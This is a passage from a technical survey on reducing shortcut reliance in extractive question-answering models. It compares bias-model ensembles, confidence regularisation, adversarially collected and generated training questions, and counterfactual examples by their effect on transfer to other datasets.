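Suppose the training dataset contains both versions of the lighthouse passage and, for simplicity, that each has only three candidate answers: Clara Voss, Emil, and either "1871" in the original passage or "Henrik Dahl" in the altered one. Early in training, the main model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in both passages. A bias model that follows the nearest-name rule gives 0.8 to Clara Voss in the original passage and 0.8 to Henrik Dahl in the altered one, with 0.1 for each of the other candidates. For the original passage, multiplying the two models' probabilities gives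 0.40, 0.03 and 0.02, and dividing these by their sum, 0.45, gives the combined probabilities.

| | Original passage | Altered passage |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Bias model | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
| Combined | 0.89, 0.07, 0.04 | 0.21, 0.12, 0.67 |
| Push, ordinary training | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Push, product of experts | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| Push, simple reweighting | 0.10 | 0.45 |

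The "push" is how strongly the example raises the main model's score for the correct answer. It equals 1 − p_c in ordinary training and 1 − p̂_c with a product of experts. On the original passage, the product of experts reduces the push to 0.11 because the combined prediction already gives the correct answer a high probability. On the altered passage, it increases the push to 0.79 because the bias model strongly favors a wrong answer, which the main model has to outweigh. The method therefore also gives extra weight to examples on which the shortcut fails.

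The last row shows a simpler method that Clark and colleagues used for comparison, which multiplies the ordinary loss by 1 − b_c. This can only shrink an example's gradient, and it does nothing useful when the bias model is equally unsure about every example. They showed this by adding an artificial marker to a dataset of sentence pairs with three possible labels. The marker ruled out one wrong label in 97% of cases, so the bias model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% almost everywhere, and the weights were nearly equal. When they tested with random markers, reweighting reached 70.4% accuracy and the product of experts 77.3%, compared with 68.1% for ordinary training.

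The product has a justification in probability theory, which depends on a strong assumption. Split an example into the shortcut feature and everything else. If the two are independent once the correct answer is known, then

P(answer | example) ∝ P(answer | everything else) × P(answer | shortcut) / P(answer)

The bias model supplies the second factor, so the main model should learn the first. Clark and colleagues left out the division by P(answer) in practice. The independence assumption often fails, because other features of an example can reveal when the shortcut is unreliable. In another experiment with artificial markers, the main model could tell when the marker was random, and it learned to cancel out the bias model's contribution. On its own, it then gave the marked label an average probability of 22.5%, compared with the 33% that a model ignoring the marker would have given. A question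 answering model that over-corrected like this would avoid the nearest name even when that name was right.

### Learned-Mixin

To fix this, Clark and colleagues let the main model decide, example by example, how much to trust the bias model:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) × log b), with g(x) = log(1 + exp(w · h(x)))

Here h(x) is a list of numbers that represents the example inside the main model, and w is a list of weights learned in training. The gate g(x) is always positive, so the model can't reverse the bias model's preferences. At g = 1 the formula is the product of experts, and at g = 0 it is ordinary training. If g were 2 in the lighthouse example, the push would be 0.015 on the original passage and 0.96 on the altered one. In the experiment with the random marker, g fell almost to 0 when the marker was unreliable, and the over-correction disappeared.

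But the model can also keep the gate closed all the time and learn the shortcut itself, which is what happened on SQuAD. Clark and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the loss:

R = λ × H(softmax(g(x) × log b)), where H(z) = −Σ_j z_j log z_j

H is the entropy, which is highest when all the probabilities are equal. A closed gate makes them equal, so the penalty keeps the gate open. On passages with added sentences, the penalty raised the average value of g from 0.13 to 5.16. The penalty's strength, λ, has to be set by hand, and Clark and colleagues chose it using the test sets. Other methods with settings tuned to each target have the same problem.

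### Tests against one known shortcut

Clark and colleagues tested these methods, mainly with an updated BiDAF model, on Jia and Liang's adversarial SQuAD, whose passages contain an added misleading sentence. The table gives F1 scores.

| Training method | Most damaging sentence added | Random candidate sentence added | Ordinary SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.5 | 53.9 | 80.6 |
| Simple reweighting | 41.6 | 53.1 | 80.6 |
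| Product of experts | 47.2 | 57.7 | 78.6 |
| Learned-Mixin | 42.3 | 53.5 | 80.4 |
| Learned-Mixin with entropy penalty | 51.8 | 60.7 | 75.9 |

The best method gained 9.3 points against the most damaging sentences and lost 4.7 on ordinary SQuAD. Part of the gain depended on knowing how the test had been made. The added sentences never share a number or pronoun with the question, so for these results the bias model left out numbers and pronouns when it compared words. When the bias model included them, the gain fell to 5.8 points. The best model still scored 24 points lower with the added sentences than without them.

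The second test, TriviaQA-CP (for "changing priors"), targets a model's tendency to choose the kinds of names that were answers in training. Clark and colleagues sorted TriviaQA's questions into those about people, those about places and the rest, using a classifier that was right about 95% of the time. In one experiment they removed all questions about places from the training data and tested only on those, and in another they did the same for people. On places, Learned-Mixin with the penalty raised EM from 41.2 to 47.8, while EM on an ordinary mix of questions fell from 59.3 to 57.7. On people, EM rose from 39.7 to 44.4 and fell by only 0.4 on the ordinary mix. The product of experts gained 3.2 points on places and 0.9 on people.

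Neither test measures transfer to an independently made dataset. Adversarial SQuAD reuses SQuAD's questions and passages, and TriviaQA-CP splits TriviaQA differently. Clark describes such test sets as "built to penalize biased models". The shortcut works on a far smaller share *a* of their questions than in the training dataset, and *a* is close to zero in adversarial SQuAD, so a model that relies less on the shortcut will almost certainly score higher. A gain on such a test is good evidence about the shortcut the test targets but gives no information about others. With a dataset such as NewsQA, both *a* and the cause of any gain are unknown.

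In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied a shortcut based on the answer's position in the passage. They trained BERT only on the 28,263 SQuAD questions whose answer is in the first sentence. It reached 85.8 F1 on test questions of that kind and 12.1 on all others. They then applied Learned-Mixin with a bias model that was given only how often answers occur in each sentence. F1 on first-sentence answers barely changed, at 85.2, and F1 on the others rose to 79.8. Overall F1 was 81.6, compared with 85.1 for a model trained on an equally large random sample of SQuAD.

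The plain product of experts failed here, raising F1 on later sentences only to 18.7, because it favoured the first sentence too weakly. Ko and colleagues set log b to 1 for words in the first sentence and 0 elsewhere, which favours the first sentence by a factor of only e, about 2.7. Learned-Mixin's gate, which multiplies log b, rose to an average of 7.42, increasing that factor to about 1,700. A product of experts depends on how confident the bias model is, as well as on whether it captures the right shortcut.

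The same methods changed BERT's overall F1 by less than 0.3 points when it was trained on all of SQuAD. Ordinary training already gave 88.7 F1 when the answer was in the first sentence and 88.6 when it was elsewhere, so the methods had no dependence on the first sentence to remove.

### Confidence regularisation

The ensemble methods, except Learned-Mixin without its penalty, tend to lower the in-distribution score. Clark and colleagues suspected that these methods effectively shrink the training dataset, since examples that the bias model already solves contribute little to the main model's training. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) examined a model trained with a product of experts and found that the drop in its score came largely from those examples.

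Their alternative keeps every example but makes the model less certain about those a shortcut can solve. It relies on distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to reproduce the probabilities of another, the teacher. They first train a teacher in the ordinary way. For each training example, let t_i be its probability for option i, and β the bias model's probability for the correct option. The student's target is

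target_i = t_i^(1−β) / Σ_j t_j^(1−β)

At β = 0 the target is the teacher's own prediction, and as β approaches 1 all options become equally likely. Suppose a teacher gives the three lighthouse candidates probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. On the original passage, where β is 0.8, the target becomes 0.472, 0.275 and 0.253. On the altered passage, where β is 0.1, it becomes 0.871, 0.076 and 0.053. The student still learns that Clara Voss is the answer to both, but with much less confidence on the original, where the nearest-name rule is enough. The student's training doesn't use the reference answer, so if the teacher is wrong on a question where the shortcut fails, the student learns the mistake with nearly the teacher's full confidence.

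Utama and colleagues mainly tested natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and did not test question answering. Models trained on the dataset MNLI tend to answer yes when the two sentences share their words, and the test set HANS contains pairs for which that answer is often wrong. Confidence regularisation raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 69.1%, while its accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84.3%. A product of experts raised accuracy on HANS by about as much but lowered it by 1.6 points on MNLI's test set.

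They also trained a student on the teacher's unchanged probabilities, without the bias model. It reached 64.4% on HANS, so 3.3 points of the 8-point gain came from distillation alone.

The method worked less well on a dataset of question pairs, where the task is to detect duplicates. A bias model based on shared words solved almost 80% of the training examples, and it solved 53% of them with a confidence above 0.8. Most targets were then close to uniform, so the student learned little from them. Accuracy on duplicates in the original dataset fell from 88.4% to 85.0%.

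### Four shortcuts at once

Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020), in *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases*, brought these methods to the transfer test proper. They trained BERT on one question answering dataset and scored it on six others, using four bias models, each with a different handicap:

- The question-word model sees only the question's "who", "when" or "where", along with the passage.
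- The empty-question model sees the passage and no question.
- The lexical-overlap model sees only the sentence of the passage that is most similar to the question.
- The shallow model is a reduced BiDAF, with small word vectors and a single recurrent layer.

To keep the bias models from memorising, each one was trained on half of the data and used to score the other half. The table shows the percentage of examples that each bias model answered correctly.

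| Dataset | Question word | Empty question | Lexical overlap | Shallow | At least one | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 17.9 | 8.8 | 51.9 | 32.7 | 61.9 | 3.4 |
| HotpotQA | 26.8 | 18.2 | 56.5 | 45.1 | 74.5 | 6.9 |
| TriviaQA | 29.6 | 26.8 | 41.6 | 21.3 | 58.1 | 6.2 |
| NewsQA | 16.2 | 7.9 | 11.4 | 17.4 | 31.8 | 1.0 |
| Natural Questions | 47.5 | 38.5 | 51.0 | 38.7 | 64.8 | 23.2 |

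Lexical overlap solves 51.9% of SQuAD but only 11.4% of NewsQA. The gap is much larger than the seven points Trischler and colleagues found when people judged whether word matching was enough. One reason is that NewsQA's passages are over four times as long, so the most similar sentence is less likely to be the right one. The figures overstate how many questions need no reading, because most SQuAD questions need only one sentence, and a model given the question and that sentence can still read it properly.

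Wu and colleagues turn the bias models' predictions into a weight for each training example in three steps. For bias model k, β_k(x) is the probability it gives to the correct word, or zero if its first choice is wrong. A scaling factor then reduces the influence of shortcuts that work on much of the dataset:

F_k = 1 − EM(bias model k) / EM(teacher)

Finally, the weight of an example is the smallest of the four products:

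F(x) = min_k [F_k × β_k(x)]

The scaling factor makes the method correct least for the strongest shortcuts, so that it doesn't weaken most of the training signal, as it did with the question pairs. Taking the minimum across the four bias models serves the same purpose, because an example then counts as biased only if all four solve it.

Training uses the weight in one of two ways. The first, which the paper calls Mb-CR, softens the teacher's probabilities as in confidence regularisation, but with F(x) in place of β. The second, a weighted loss called Mb-WL, leaves the teacher's probabilities unchanged and multiplies the example's loss by 1 − F(x). In both, the loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.

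With these choices, the method changes training very little. In SQuAD, about 97% of examples get a weight of zero and count the same as in plain distillation. In Natural Questions, about 23% get a positive weight, but the minimum keeps it small. The lexical-overlap model solves 51.0% of the examples, and an ordinary model reaches 63.7 EM on held-out questions. If the teacher's EM is about the same, F_k for lexical overlap is 1 − 51.0/63.7, or 0.20, and no example's loss can shrink by more than a fifth. The weighting would then remove less than 5% of the training signal over the whole dataset.

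### Gains on six unseen datasets

None of the six transfer datasets was used in training. BioASQ has questions about biomedical articles, DuoRC about film plots, TextbookQA about school textbooks and RACE about passages from English exams. DROP questions require combining facts from Wikipedia, and RelationExtraction has template questions like those of QA-ZRE. The table gives EM for models trained on Natural Questions. Its second column gives the lexical-overlap model's score on each dataset, a rough measure of how well that shortcut works there.

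| Transfer dataset | Lexical-overlap model | Ordinary training | Weighted loss | Softened teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 14.6 | 19.1 | 21.8 | 21.3 |
| RACE | 15.1 | 20.5 | 22.9 | 23.0 |
| BioASQ | 25.9 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 36.4 |
| TextbookQA | 15.4 | 30.9 | 33.9 | 34.7 |
| RelationExtraction | 57.6 | 63.7 | 63.1 | 64.0 |
| DuoRC | 24.5 | 34.8 | 36.6 | 38.7 |
| Average | | 34.0 | 35.7 | 36.4 |

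The average transfer gain was 1.72 points for the weighted loss and 2.36 for the softened teacher. On RelationExtraction, where the shortcut works far more often than elsewhere, the score fell 0.7 points with the weighted loss and rose only 0.3 with the softened teacher. The two-group formula predicts this pattern for a method that reduces reliance on the shortcut. But there is only one dataset of this kind, so these results could have other causes, such as its template questions or very short passages. Some test sets are also small. RACE has 674 questions, so the weighted loss's gain of 2.4 points is about 16 more correct answers.

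Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the other training datasets. Each cell below gives the gain from the weighted loss, then the gain from the softened teacher. Gains are in EM, except for NewsQA, where they are in F1.

| Training dataset | Examples all four bias models solve | In-distribution gain | Average transfer gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 23.2% | +1.24, +1.29 | +1.72, +2.36 |
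| HotpotQA | 6.9% | +1.00, +0.99 | +0.57, +0.40 |
| TriviaQA | 6.2% | +1.63, +0.85 | +0.75, +0.82 |
| SQuAD | 3.4% | +0.58, +0.15 | +0.69, +0.76 |
| NewsQA | 1.0% | −0.26, +0.14 | +0.49, −0.10 |

They expected little benefit from NewsQA because few of its examples are biased, and they found little. Natural Questions, which has by far the most biased examples, gave the largest gains. But the gains from the three datasets in between don't follow the order of their bias. Natural Questions is also the largest of the five datasets, and its size may account for some of its gains.

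The in-distribution gains are harder to explain by reduced reliance on shortcuts. A method that only reduced that reliance should lower the in-distribution score or leave it unchanged, since the shortcuts still work on held-out questions from the same dataset. A rise in both in-distribution and transfer scores looks more like a general improvement in the model.

### Distillation as another explanation

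Distillation could produce such an improvement, because a teacher's probabilities contain more information than a single marked answer. For instance, they can indicate that a slightly longer span would be almost as good. When Wu and colleagues kept the bias weights but trained on the reference answers instead of a teacher's probabilities, the weighted loss scored 1.95 EM points lower on the transfer datasets. Its gain over ordinary training had been 1.72 points, so without distillation the method was slightly worse than ordinary training. F1 fell by 1.34 points, which left about a third of the original 1.96-point gain.

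Their experiments did not include the reverse comparison, distillation without bias weights, which would have shown how much the bias models added. In the natural language inference experiments of Utama and colleagues, distillation alone accounted for about 40% of the gain, though the bias weights in those experiments were much stronger.

Some of their other comparisons could mean either that the bias weights help or that distillation brings the benefit and the weights reduce it. With only the lexical-overlap model, the softened teacher's transfer gain fell from 2.36 to 0.29 points, and its in-distribution score was 5.3 points below that of ordinary training. Each of the other three bias models also did worse alone than all four together. But using a single bias model also weakens the signal from many more examples, because the minimum no longer protects them. Removing the scaling factor,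 which makes the weights larger, lowered the transfer score by 1.34 points with the softened teacher but raised it by 0.38 with the weighted loss.

Distillation can also pass a shortcut from one model to another. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found that students often diverge from their teachers on out-of-distribution data, and that a student may amplify the bias left in a partly debiased teacher. The teachers here had no protection against shortcuts. Wu and colleagues didn't measure how much their students relied on any of the four shortcuts, though Mikula and colleagues later measured such reliance for two methods of this family.

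### Earlier methods and several training datasets

For comparison, Wu and colleagues ran two earlier methods with the same bias weights. Confidence regularisation with lexical overlap alone gained 0.29 points. Debiased Focal Loss, which averages the weights of several bias models, gained 0.36 points on the transfer datasets and 0.66 in-distribution. All these models were trained on Natural Questions.

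They also trained one model on all five datasets together, which alone raised the average on the six transfer datasets to 44.1 EM, ten points above the model trained only on Natural Questions. The weighted loss raised this average by 1.28 points and the softened teacher by 1.14. Scores on TextbookQA rose by 4.3 and 5.5 points respectively, while those on DROP, RACE and RelationExtraction fell slightly. Without TextbookQA, the softened teacher's average gain would be about 0.3 points.

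With five training datasets, Debiased Focal Loss gained 0.36 EM on the transfer datasets, clearly less than the softened teacher, but their F1 gains were close, at 1.18 and 1.32 respectively. Much of the difference in EM therefore probably comes more from marking the exact boundaries of answers than from finding the right place in the passage.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still propose such methods, but recent tests provide little evidence about transfer between question answering datasets. Wang and Lee (2026), in *Enhancing the QA Model through a Multi-domain Debiasing Framework*, applied Wu and colleagues' published bias weights to ELECTRA-small, a compact pretrained network. They tested only on SQuAD and the two versions of adversarial SQuAD. When they trained on SQuAD alone, confidence regularisation raised F1 by 0.6 points on SQuAD, 1.0 on the adversarial version that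 adds the most damaging sentence and 1.3 on the version that adds a random one.

With four more training datasets, the gains grew to 1.5, 2.6 and 2.4 points. But the baseline was trained only on SQuAD, so the extra data could account for the increase. Wang and Lee also examined 100 of the baseline's errors on the adversarial passages. They attributed 61 to matching words between question and passage, and their final model corrected four of those 61.

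Other recent work uses classification tasks. *DBR* (2025) uses a single-layer network, trained on at most 3,000 examples, as its bias model and tests on three language understanding tasks, with HANS among the test sets. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports results on SNLI, an older inference dataset, with a bias model that is given only one of the two sentences. Accuracy fell slightly, from 89.30% to 89.10%, while the share of predictions that agreed with the bias model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. The bias model was right 45.80% of the time, and a perfect model would agree with it at that rate, so agreement has fallen about as far as it can without the main model getting more answers wrong.

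In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a method that needs no bias model. It gives less weight to an example if learning from it would change the network in a different direction from learning on a separate validation set. They tested it on three artificial tasks with a network of about 3.2 million parameters. In one task, the network must decide whether two numbers add up to at least ten, and the shortcut is to check whether the first is at least five. The shortcut determined 70% of the training labels, but the validation set followed only the true rule. A comparable validation set for SQuAD would have to consist of questions on which the shortcuts don't help, and collecting those requires knowing the shortcuts.

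## Changing the training data instead of the training method

Reweighting can only change how much each question already in a dataset counts during training. Other researchers change the data itself by paying people to write harder questions, generating questions with a language model, editing existing examples or discarding the easy ones. They usually judge the result by the same transfer test. But new questions may also differ from the old ones in wording, topic and kind of answer, and any of these differences may happen to suit the transfer dataset.

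### Questions that a model gets wrong

Workers wrote the questions in AdversarialQA while a SQuAD-trained model tried to answer them, and the dataset contains only questions the model got wrong. Bartolo and colleagues counted the model's answer as correct if it overlapped with the worker's answer with an F1 above 40%, in which case the worker had to try again. Suppose the model follows the nearest-name rule on the original passage about the Orrin Lighthouse. It can answer "Who designed the Orrin Lighthouse?", so that question is rejected. It gets "Whose sister designed the lighthouse?" wrong, because the answer is Emil but the nearest name is Clara Voss, so that question is kept. The interface also advised workers to avoid words from the passage.

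Workers wrote questions to beat BiDAF, BERT-Large and RoBERTa (a version of BERT pretrained for longer on more text), which gave 10,000 training questions for each model. The comparison set is 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages. The table gives F1 for RoBERTa trained on each set. The three middle columns are the test parts of AdversarialQA, named after the model that the workers had to beat.

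| Training questions | SQuAD | BiDAF part | BERT part | RoBERTa part | DROP | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

Training on the adversarial questions raised scores on AdversarialQA by 3 to 19 points, but the comparison is uneven. A question entered those test sets only if a SQuAD-trained model had answered it incorrectly, which puts any similar model at a disadvantage. Part of that disadvantage depends on the random seed used in training. The original RoBERTa model scored 5.9 F1 on the questions selected because it had failed them, but when Bartolo and colleagues retrained RoBERTa on SQuAD with a different seed, it scored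 26.7 on the same questions.

Natural Questions is a better test because its questions were collected without a model. Questions written against BiDAF raised the score there by 4.1 points and those written against BERT raised it by 0.8, but those written against RoBERTa lowered it by 1.2. The large gains on DROP are harder to interpret because its questions also had to be ones that a BiDAF model answered incorrectly.

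The training sets contain equal numbers of questions about the same passages, so neither the amount of data nor the choice of text can explain these differences. But different people wrote SQuAD and AdversarialQA, several years apart, and Bartolo and colleagues used their own procedure to train and screen workers. Any of these factors could cause a difference between the trained models.

### A randomised comparison

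*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) removed these differences by assigning workers to groups at random. One group tried to fool BERT-Large, another a large ELECTRA model, and a third wrote questions without a model. All three groups worked from the same 10,000 openings of Wikipedia articles, wrote five questions on each passage they were given, and received the same base pay. In total, 741 people wrote questions.

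Random assignment spreads differences between writers, such as how careful they are, across the groups, so systematic differences between the questions must come from the task itself. Comparing two existing datasets can't establish this, even if their sizes and passages match, because researchers can match only the properties they know about. The task included a bonus of $0.15 for each question that fooled the model, enough to double a worker's pay, so the experiment measures the combined effect of the model and the bonus.

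The researchers also compared three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. For each passage, they put whichever of the five adversarial questions had fooled BERT in the first set, the same number of random adversarial questions in the second, and the same number of random standard questions in the third. The table shows the EM scores of models trained on each set, averaged over the three parts of AdversarialQA and over the twelve datasets that Fisch and colleagues had put into a common format.

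| Trained model | Training questions | AdversarialQA | Twelve datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Standard | 17.7 | 33.2 |
| BERT | Adversarial, chosen at random | 19.5 | 30.2 |
| BERT | Adversarial, fooled the model | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| RoBERTa | Standard | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| RoBERTa | Adversarial, chosen at random | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa | Adversarial, fooled the model | 32.8 | 38.0 |

Training on adversarial questions improved RoBERTa's performance on other adversarial questions considerably, but BERT's only slightly or not at all. On the twelve datasets, both models did better when trained on standard questions. For BERT, the advantage over training on questions that had fooled the model was statistically significant on nine of the twelve.

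This is compatible with the small gains on Natural Questions in the earlier experiment. Those gains came mainly from questions written to fool BiDAF, a much weaker model than the two Kaushik and colleagues used, and were smaller when the questions were written to fool stronger models.

Labelling errors may be one reason why questions that fooled the model were worse training data than random ones from the same workers. If a worker highlights the wrong answer, a model that answers correctly counts as fooled, so selecting questions that fooled the model also selects mislabelled ones. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check about a fifth of the questions and discarded all the work of anyone with too many errors, but some errors surely remained. In AdversarialQA's validation and test sets, between 12% and 17% of the questions failed a check in which three more people tried to answer them.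 Bartolo and colleagues removed these questions but did not check the training questions this way.

The selection also changed what the questions were about. In held-out sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the standard questions began with "when", compared with 50 of the questions that fooled BERT, probably because workers had noticed that the model was good at finding dates. A model trained on the questions that fooled BERT therefore gets little practice with "when" questions, which are common in most datasets. Neither experiment measured how much a model relied on a specific shortcut, but later researchers measured this for a model trained on AdversarialQA.

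### When added data resemble the transfer dataset

DROP was a clear exception to the overall result. RoBERTa scored 24.4 EM on it after training on standard questions and 38.1 after training on random adversarial ones. Of 100 questions from each training set, 18 adversarial questions and 7 standard ones needed numerical reasoning, and DROP has many such questions. The gain of about 14 points may have come from practice with numbers, and the model may still rely on word overlap as much as before.

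The same problem can arise with any change to the data. If a researcher adds questions about medical abstracts and then tests on BioASQ, the score will probably rise because the training data now contains similar vocabulary.

The simplest control for the effect of extra data is to add the same number of standard questions to the baseline. Kaushik and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on 23,100 examples from Natural Questions, alone and together with each of the new sets. Adding random adversarial questions raised its average EM on the twelve datasets from 46.6 to 47.0, but adding the same number of standard questions raised it more, to 47.7. Adding the questions that had fooled BERT lowered it to 42.2.

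Using the same passages for both sets rules out familiarity with the source text, but not familiarity with a style of question. Ruling out the latter requires transfer datasets whose questions were written by different people and in a different way from those in the added data. Testing on several datasets, some similar to the added data and some not, is even more informative. If the gain appears only on the similar ones, familiarity is the more likely cause.

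### Generated questions

Adversarial questions written by people are expensive to collect, so *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to write similar ones. A separate model first marks spans in a Wikipedia passage that could be answers. The network, trained on 10,000 SQuAD questions and on AdversarialQA, then writes a question for each span. Six question answering models answer each question. If at least five give the intended answer, it stays as the label. Otherwise, if at least two agree, their answer becomes the new label. If none agree, the question is discarded.

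This filtering raised F1 on the RoBERTa part of AdversarialQA from 32.8 to 45.9. The lower score came from training on 566,730 unfiltered questions, and the higher one from training on the 380,785 that remained after relabelling and dropping spans that the first model was unsure about. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) similarly finds that synthetic reading-comprehension questions are most useful when researchers filter them.

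The final model trained on 314,811 generated questions and then on SQuAD and AdversarialQA. In a randomised trial, crowdworkers fooled it on 8.8% of their questions, compared with 17.6% for a model trained without the generated data. Another version trained on 1.5 million more questions about other Wikipedia passages. Workers fooled it more often (12.3%), although its average score on six of the twelve common-format datasets was slightly higher (66.9 F1 against 66.3).

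The generated data improved scores on nine of the twelve datasets, one of which was SQuAD. The largest gain was 8.8 F1 points on SearchQA, while the version with more questions lost 5.3 points on TriviaQA. These final comparisons don't control for the amount of training data.

Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues compared question generators using the same amount of data from each, about 87,600 questions. When the generator had been trained on AdversarialQA, models trained on its questions scored 33.3 F1 on the RoBERTa part of that dataset, compared with 22.3 when it had been trained only on SQuAD. On SQuAD, the SQuAD-only generator gave the better result, 82.6 F1 against 80.1.

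A generator that imitates SQuAD can also strengthen SQuAD's shortcuts. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa tested this in *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?* (2021), using the same overlap measure as Sen and Saffari, the share of a question's words that also occur in the passage. If a passage contains every word of "Who designed the Orrin Lighthouse?" except "who", the question's overlap is 4/5. Rewording it as "Who planned the beacon?" lowers the overlap to 1/4 if only "the" occurs in the passage. All four neural generators they examined produced questions with more overlap than SQuAD's own, because the generators had learned to copy words from the passage.

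They then added each generator's questions to the training data for BERT-base and BERT-Large and scored the models separately on SQuAD questions with an overlap of at most 0.3. The generated data lowered EM on these questions in 9 of 16 comparisons across two model sizes and two sets of held-out questions. On the rest of SQuAD, the data usually helped BERT-base.

Shinoda and colleagues proposed a much simpler method. A program takes each SQuAD question and replaces words that also appear in the passage with random synonyms from a dictionary, leaving common words such as "the" alone. It keeps the new question if it overlaps less with the passage. The 70,000 new questions are sometimes clumsy ("How many text file remain classified?"), but training with them raised BERT-base's EM on low-overlap test questions from 70.9 to 73.6, while its score on the other questions fell by 0.1.

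BERT-Large gained only 0.5 points on low-overlap questions and lost 1.4 on the others. By the two-group formula, such a model would score lower than the baseline on any dataset where more than about a quarter of the questions have high overlap, and in SQuAD over 90% do. An ordinary transfer test could therefore fail to show the improvement, although Shinoda and colleagues did not run one.

### Counterfactual examples

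A counterfactual example is an existing example changed slightly so that its answer is different. Researchers hope that a model trained on both versions will learn which details determine the answer. In *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA*, Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney (2021) build such examples from passages that a search system returns because they are related to the question, although they don't answer it. For a question about the captain of Richmond Football Club, the system also returns passages about the captain of the club's reserve team. A network trained on Natural Questions then writes a question whose answer is the reserve captain, and a filter keeps the version closest in wording to the original.

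They added 90,000 such questions to 90,000 from Natural Questions. For comparison, they added the same number of generated questions about either the original passages or random Wikipedia passages. The table gives exact match (EM) scores.

| Added questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | BioASQ | AdversarialQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 13.7 | 50.6 | 35.9 | 27.0 |
| About the original passages | 67.7 | 10.8 | 42.7 | 30.6 | 19.4 |
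| About random passages | 74.3 | 12.9 | 45.5 | 32.6 | 23.3 |
| From near misses | 79.9 | 15.4 | 53.4 | 42.9 | 28.9 |

Neither the amount of data nor a general familiarity with generated questions can explain the gains in the last row, since the same number of other generated questions lowered every score. But the rows differ in how Paranjape and colleagues selected the questions as well as in their passages. For the original passages, they chose the generated questions that differed most from the original wording, because this worked better there, and for the near misses they chose the most similar.

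They also measured consistency, which is how often a model that answers a question correctly also answers a slightly changed version correctly. On pairs made by their own method, training on the near-miss data raised consistency by 11.5 points when the change was to the thing asked about and by 13.2 points when the change was to what was asked about that thing. On three sets of pairs from other sources, the gains were 1.2, 4.1 and 4.2 points. Much of the larger gains therefore probably comes from familiarity with the method's own questions.

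*CATfOOD* (Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych, 2023) used language models with 6 to 20 billion parameters to write the new questions. It added about 50,000 to 70,000 of them to SQuAD and trained RoBERTa-base on the combined data. Questions from the best generator, GPT-NeoXT, raised the average EM on six other test sets by 4.2 points. EM rose by 7.9 points on TriviaQA, 5.9 on Natural Questions and 5.3 on BioASQ, but by only 1.5 on Jia and Liang's adversarial SQuAD, and it fell by 0.2 on NewsQA. If the model had mainly become less reliant on word overlap, the gain on adversarial SQuAD should have been among the largest.

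Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the BioASQ result to GPT-NeoXT's pretraining on medical articles. A generator can thus make the training data resemble a transfer dataset even when nobody deliberately adds text from that field. They also compared the near-miss method, whose question-generating model had been trained on Natural Questions, one of the six test sets. The method's 4.3-point gain there is therefore not clear evidence of transfer. None of their comparisons added an equal number of ordinary questions to SQuAD.

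*COFFEQA* (Kehelella and Dutta, 2026) gives its method and the baseline the same number of training examples. GPT-4o-mini replaces the answer in a passage with another of the same type and adjusts the surrounding grammar. A small student model learns from a larger teacher on 16 to 256 examples, half of them original and half altered, while the baseline's examples are all original. The students were trained on Natural Questions and tested on DROP, DuoRC and RelationExtraction. Mixing in altered examples raised average F1 from 53.4 to 54.5 for a T5 student and from 57.1 to 57.8 for a Qwen2.5 student.

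Even these small gains may not come from the altered passages. The baseline uses the examples the teacher is least certain about, and Kehelella and Dutta show that such examples make distillation worse. Their method uses half as many of them. A baseline with randomly chosen examples would separate the two effects.

Replacing an answer also seems unlikely to discourage the nearest-name rule. If "Greta Lind" replaces "Clara Voss" throughout the lighthouse passage, the new name is exactly as close to "designed" as the old one was, so the rule still gives the right answer. The altered passage can teach a model to take answers from the text instead of from memory, but to penalise the rule, an example must change either the nearest name or the correct answer, but not both.

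### Transfer and resistance to small edits

Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, compared how several interventions affect transfer and adversarial robustness, which in their experiments means answering correctly after small edits to the input, such as swapped letters or synonyms. For question answering, they trained BERT on Natural Questions. In the table, the transfer column shows the average EM on six other datasets, and the last column shows the average EM on Natural Questions test examples after six kinds of edit.

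| Training | Natural Questions | Transfer | Edited questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.8 | 32.9 | 59.5 |
| Five more datasets | 65.1 | 42.7 | 61.0 |
| Added questions with word-level edits | 63.8 | 32.4 | 60.5 |
| Softened teacher (Wu and colleagues) | 64.6 | 34.3 | 60.6 |
| Filtering to 10% of the data | 49.6 | 21.4 | 47.4 |

Adding edited questions to the training data lowered the transfer score by 0.6 points but raised the score on edited questions by 1.0. Part of the reason is again that the training and test questions were similar. The largest of the six gains, 2.4 points, was on test questions edited by the same program that had made the training questions.

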